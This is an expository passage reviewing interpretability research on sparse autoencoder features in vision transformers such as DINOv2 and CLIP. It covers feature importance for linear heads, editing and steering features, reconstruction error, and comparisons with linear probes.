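A linear head computes each output as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. If the rows of $A$ are activation vectors and $W$ has one row of weights per output, the outputs are $Y = AW^\top$. Replacing $A$ with its SAE reconstruction $ZD$ gives

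$$Y = (ZD)W^\top = Z\,(DW^\top).$$

The matrix $DW^\top$ has one entry for each pair of a feature and an output. The entry for feature $i$ and output $c$ is the dot product $D_i \cdot w_c$, which is how much the output rises for each unit of the feature. Fel and colleagues multiply it by the feature's mean activation to get its mean importance:

$$\text{importance}_{i,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(D_i \cdot w_c).$$

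Suppose a snout feature has the atom $(1, 0)$ and a grass feature has the atom $(0.6, 0.8)$. A head uses the weights $(2, -1)$ for "rabbit" and $(0, 0.5)$ for "fox". Each unit of the snout feature adds 2 to the rabbit score and nothing to the fox score, while each unit of the grass feature adds 0.4 to both.

In an image with 3 units of snout and 2.5 of grass, the rabbit score is $3 \times 2 + 2.5 \times 0.4 = 7$ and the fox score is 1. Removing the snout feature lowers the rabbit score to 1, tying it with the fox score. Removing the grass feature lowers both scores by 1, so the rabbit score is still 6 higher.

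Mean importance can rank the two features in the opposite order. If snouts are rare and have a mean activation of 0.3, while grass is common and has a mean activation of 2, their importances for "rabbit" are 0.6 and 0.8. Grass ranks higher, although it can't help the head tell a rabbit from a fox. Comparing a feature's weights across classes would show this, but its importance for a single class doesn't.

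For a linear head, several standard ways of assigning credit to features, such as multiplying the gradient by the input or removing features one at a time, give the same result up to a constant factor. The derivation of this equivalence requires the head to read the vectors the SAE describes. If the SAE belongs to an earlier layer, a feature's effect also depends on the attention and feedforward layers in between, so researchers have to edit the feature and run the rest of the network to measure that effect.

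DINOv2 also has features that this kind of head can't use. Hundreds of the 32,000 features fire only on the registers and seem to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. The classification head that Fel and colleagues describe reads the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, so it receives nothing directly from these features. Another feature fires on the CLS token in every image and nowhere else. If its strength is constant, it adds the same amount to a class's score for every image.

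### Different features for different tasks

Fel and colleagues calculated how important dictionary features are to three heads on DINOv2: classification, which names the object in an ImageNet picture; segmentation, which assigns a class to each region; and depth estimation, which estimates distance from a single image. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary and depth estimation the smallest. They think this is probably because the classification head has more independent outputs, so it doesn't show that classification is a more complex task.

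The 100 most important features for each task also had more similar directions than 100 random features. Fel and colleagues suggest that each task uses its own low-dimensional part of the feature space. But some similarity follows from how they selected the features. Suppose a head has a single output direction, and every selected feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Even if the feature directions are otherwise random, their average cosine with each other is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, compared with zero for unselected random directions. A fairer baseline would be the top 100 features for heads with random weights.

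The 50 most important segmentation features all fire along the edges of objects. They respond to different content, such as animal ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins, but their directions form a tight cluster. The absence of features for the insides of objects is a little surprising, since the head also has to classify what is inside an outline. One possible reason is that an edge feature helps with many classes, while a feature for sand helps with only one or two. A ranking for the whole task would then favour edges even if the head depended on the sand feature to recognise sand.

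For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the 100 most important features responded. The features formed three main groups:

- **Perspective.** These features respond to converging lines. Warping the image or filtering out everything but fine detail changed them most.
- **Shadow.** These respond to gradual changes in light and to cast shadows. They were mainly sensitive to a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings.
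- **Texture.** These respond to transitions between areas with more and less fine detail. Both blurring and the median filter affected them.

People also use these cues to judge depth in a flat picture, and DINOv2 learned features for them without any depth labels. The groups overlap, because many features responded to several kinds of alteration and each alteration changes more than one cue. Blurring, for instance, removes texture but also softens the lines that indicate perspective. The experiment shows what activates the features, and the depth head's weights show that the head uses them. To find out how much the depth estimate depends on shadows, one would have to remove the shadow features and measure the error.

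### Features that fire away from the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fires almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. A map of where the rabbit class's Elsewhere feature fires looks just like the map for a grass feature.

They distinguished the two by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the feature responded, using a method called RISE. Each pixel's score is the feature's average activation over all the masks that leave that pixel visible:

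$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right].$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the masked image and $f$ is the ViT followed by the SAE. Each map took 8,000 runs of the network.

Suppose an image contains only a rabbit and grass, and each mask shows each part with a probability of one half. A feature that fires whenever the rabbit is visible gets a score of 1 for the rabbit and 0.5 for the grass. A grass detector gets the reverse. The Elsewhere features fired in other parts of the image, but the animal had the highest score for them, and they stopped firing when it was removed.

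The masking rules out a plain background feature. This matters for work on misleading cues, because someone looking only at the activation map could conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings. The masking doesn't establish whether the feature depends on a rabbit or on any prominent object, but replacing the rabbit with a dog would test that.

Fel and colleagues interpret Elsewhere features as a kind of logic, "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler explanation is that attention may spread the information "this image contains a rabbit" to all patches, including those on the rabbit. The SAE has only about eight active features per token, so on the rabbit it may use one atom that combines this information with fur or ears. The Elsewhere feature would then stay at zero there because of feature absorption, and the "not the object" part would come from the SAE.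 Projecting the rabbit's own patches onto the Elsewhere direction, without the limit on active features, would help distinguish these explanations.

Elsewhere features may rank high partly because they cover more area. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of 256 patches. A rabbit feature with strength 4 on those patches averages 0.63 over the image, while an Elsewhere feature with strength 1 on the other 216 averages 0.84. The head reads the average, so a weak signal in many patches can count for more than a strong one in a few. Fel and colleagues suggest that this makes classification more robust when something hides part of the object.

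### Removing feathers, sand and cars

Stevens and colleagues edited features in the second-to-last layer of CLIP and DINOv2 and left the networks and heads otherwise unchanged. For CLIP, they trained a linear head to recognise 200 bird species from the CLS token, with 79.9% accuracy. A user selects part of a bird, sees which SAE features are active there, lowers one of them, and checks the new prediction.

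| Original prediction | Feature suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, similar but not blue |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a gray chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, with similar wing bars but no red |

Each newly predicted species lacks the suppressed trait, which random damage to the vector would not guarantee. But any edit that lowers the correct species' score tends to change the prediction to the second-ranked species, which is usually a similar bird. If the gray kingbird was already ranked second, suppressing an unrelated feature could have produced the same result. The examples don't show how often the edit works, or how often suppressing a random active feature changes the prediction to the same species.

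For segmentation, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear head on DINOv2's patch tokens to assign each patch one of 151 classes. The head's mean intersection over union was 35.1%. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages over classes. They acknowledge that this score is well below the best methods but consider it good enough for testing edits.

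Suppressing a sand feature in every patch of a beach scene made the head relabel the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while the other patches hardly changed. Suppressing features for paintings and toilets removed those objects from the predicted map. When a bed feature was suppressed, the head labelled the bedspread as a table, but it labelled the pillows "pillow", which is sensible. Suppressing a car feature also removed a van, so the feature probably represents more than cars.

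Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged patches as evidence that the features are functionally independent. The strength of that evidence depends on the edit. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing in a patch where it was already zero, so most of the image would stay the same whatever the feature's direction. The unchanged patches are better evidence if the edit pushes every vector in the negative direction, which the researchers' interface allows. Setting the feature to zero still tests for some side effects, because the last layer's attention could carry a change from the sand to other patches.

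The documentation for their code, *Module contrib.semseg*, describes a more systematic version that automatically finds SAE features for each class, suppresses them, and records the accuracy for that class before and after. Recording the change for all the other classes too would quantify the claimed independence.

### How many features can steer CLIP?

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely each feature can push CLIP's output in a particular direction. It found that 10 to 15% of both SAE features and the network's own neurons are steerable. An SAE still provides thousands more steerable units because it has many more units. In a dictionary of 49,152 features, the size of the Prisma SAEs, 10 to 15% would be about 4,900 to 7,400.

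By this measure, a single SAE feature is therefore no more likely to be steerable than a neuron. The larger number of SAE features could be an advantage, but less so if hundreds of them steer CLIP towards much the same words.

The score also depends on technical choices. *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post about the metric, explains that the researchers applied a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one and makes the largest stand out. The post acknowledges that the metric has many flaws. One problem with a softmax is that a stronger edit can look more precise even when it favours the same outputs in the same proportion. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 4 and 2 become 0.88 and 0.12.

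Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features to make CLIP less dependent on misleading cues. They report better performance on three problems:

- CelebA contains photographs of faces in which attributes such as hair colour and gender tend to occur together.
- Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds that usually, but not always, match the species' habitat.
- Typographic attacks put a misleading word in the picture, such as "iPod" on an apple.

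For typographic attacks, they report the best defence at the time. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than a few changed predictions, because performance on each problem is measured over a whole set of images. Editing worked best in the middle layers, where raters found SAE features harder to interpret in other ViTs, so a feature doesn't have to be easy to name to be useful for editing.

### Edits that reach another model

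The edits so far affected a head trained for one task. A multimodal language model is a more demanding test because it can describe anything in the picture. LLaVA, for example, passes image vectors from CLIP to a language model, which answers questions about the image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing SAE features in CLIP's image network steers LLaVA's answers without any change to the model itself.

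The language model was not trained with the SAE, so its response suggests that the SAE's directions carry information that other networks can use. We can judge how specific this information is by what else changes in the answer. The edit is precise if raising a feature for pencils makes the model mention a pencil but still describe the rest of the scene correctly. If the model mentions only pencils, the edit may have overridden the other information from the image.

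*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment, but with an SAE inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model. When the model was asked for a story about Alice and Bob, raising a feature for canoes and kayaks moved the story from a cozy living room to a paddle on calm water. This result concerns how the language model represents canoes, not how the ViT does.

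Image generators make the effect of an edit visible. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, edited features of CLIP's image embeddings and generated pictures from the results. The features included ones for golden retrievers, image borders and "there being two of something". Many of them produced the same thing that activated them. Combining edits could, for example, transfer a subject from one picture to another.

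Testing whether a feature's effect on the output matches what activates it is useful because the two can differ. A feature that activates on snow might be detecting white areas, in which case raising it would produce a white wall as readily as a ski slope.

Olson and colleagues also steered an image generator, Stable Diffusion, but through its text encoder, so their result is only weak evidence about ViTs. After steering, the images matched a prompt naming the added attribute slightly better than they matched the original prompt (a CLIP similarity of 0.228 against 0.216, over 100 pairs of prompts and attributes). But steering also reduced the images' similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the 0.012 difference that counts as success. Comparing the unsteered images with the extended prompt would show how much of that 0.012 comes from steering.

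### Edits outside the normal range

Editing a feature can produce a vector that no real image would. Later layers were not trained on such vectors, so a change in the output may show only how the network responds to unusual input. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering with ordinary SAE features tended to give noisier images than steering with the proposed alternative, which includes units tied to named concepts. UnCLIP generated the images from CLIP image embeddings. But Daujotas reports that edits preserved image quality, so the problem probably depends on the feature and the strength of the edit.

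Normalisation makes large edits less selective because it shrinks the other features. Suppose a vector has length 10 and we add a perpendicular feature direction with a strength of 20. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2} = 22.4$. If the next step scales the vector back to length 10, the other features shrink to 45% of their original strength.

Suppressing a feature is usually safer than raising it far above its normal maximum, but it can still produce an unusual vector. If snouts always come with fur, for example, suppressing the fur feature can leave a vector with a snout and no fur. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing an activation with its value in another image instead of an arbitrary number. They can also make an edit of the same size in a random direction and check whether it has a similar effect.

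A partly random SAE would be a stricter control. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on a language model, one such SAE edited facts about as well as a fully trained one, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the SAE found the network's own units.

Adding almost any direction to a linear head's input will change its output, because the direction's dot product with the head's weights is rarely exactly zero. It is more informative to check which outputs change, by how much, and whether the feature's meaning predicts those changes. The bird examples do reasonably well by this standard, but there are few of them.

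### What the code leaves out

The derivation for linear heads assumed that $A = ZD$, but every SAE leaves an error. If $a = zD + e$, the score for output $c$ is

$$w_c \cdot a = \sum_i z_i\,(D_i \cdot w_c) + w_c \cdot e .$$

A small error can still affect a head's score noticeably if it lies in a direction the head reads. In the earlier example, the code gave the vector $(4.5, 2)$ and a rabbit score of 7. Suppose the true vector was $(5, 1.5)$. The error, $(0.5, -0.5)$, has less than 2% of the true vector's squared length, but the true score is 8.5, so the error accounts for 18% of it. Explained variance, such as the DINOv2 dictionary's 88%, therefore doesn't measure what share of a head's score the features account for.

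The error doesn't have to spoil an edit. Instead of replacing the whole vector with an edited reconstruction, one can add only the change:

$$a' = a + (z'_i - z_i)\,D_i .$$

This preserves the SAE's reconstruction error, and a linear head's output changes by exactly $(z'_i - z_i)(D_i \cdot w_c)$. It doesn't show that the listed features explain the head's decision, since part of the decision may come from information that the SAE missed.

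Comparing a classifier trained on the codes with one trained on the original vectors can reveal whether the codes are missing information. Olson and colleagues made this comparison using ImageNet, then tested both classifiers on a different kind of image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Test images | DINOv2 vectors | DINOv2 codes | CLIP vectors | CLIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
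| ImageNet validation | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 |
| New photographs | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 |
| Sketches | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 |

The codes can do better than the vectors because the SAE's ReLU lets a linear classifier use thresholds it could not apply to the vectors directly. The larger number of inputs alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, since an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors.

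In tests by Olson and colleagues, using SAE codes instead of the original vectors lowered average accuracy across four unfamiliar image sets, from 67.6% to 66.7% for DINOv2 and from 55.8% to 55.4% for CLIP. For a ResNet, accuracy fell on every set. Overall, these results don't support the researchers' conclusion that SAE codes improve generalization to unfamiliar images. The gains that did occur are small enough that tuning could matter, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original vectors.

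The drop of almost nine points on artistic images is the clearest sign that the SAE features miss some information. The SAE learned from ImageNet's photographs, so it may lack features for some properties that DINOv2 uses to recognise a rabbit in a cartoon. If so, explanations based on SAE features are least reliable for the images that differ most from the SAE's training data.

### Would a simple probe do as well?

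If we already know which property we want to edit, we may not need an SAE. With labelled images, we can train a linear probe for "water background", or subtract the average vector for images without water from the average for images with it. Either method gives a direction to remove. Olson and colleagues' table compares accuracy rather than editing, and the codes have no consistent advantage in it.

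Alternatives to SAEs also did better in Klotz and colleagues' tests with annotated attributes and, by a small margin, in the experiment that removed graffiti features. Joseph and colleagues' defence against typographic attacks is the best case for SAEs here, because it did better than earlier defences on a task where people already knew what to remove.

Training a probe requires someone to name the property first, whereas an SAE can suggest that CLIP recognises a Canada warbler by its necklace before anyone has labelled necklaces. Stevens and colleagues use SAEs this way, to generate hypotheses to test with edits. This advantage is a reason to use SAEs for finding properties, not for editing them. Once an SAE has suggested "necklace", a probe trained on a few dozen labelled birds might provide a cleaner direction for the edit.

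A fair test would give each method the same target and compare how much of the unwanted behaviour it removes for a given loss of accuracy elsewhere. For language models, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) sets up such a comparison by treating SAEs, linear probes and two other methods as encoders and decoders in a common framework, with steering vectors and prompting as baselines. The same design would suit Waterbirds, with the background as the target and any drop in bird recognition as the loss.
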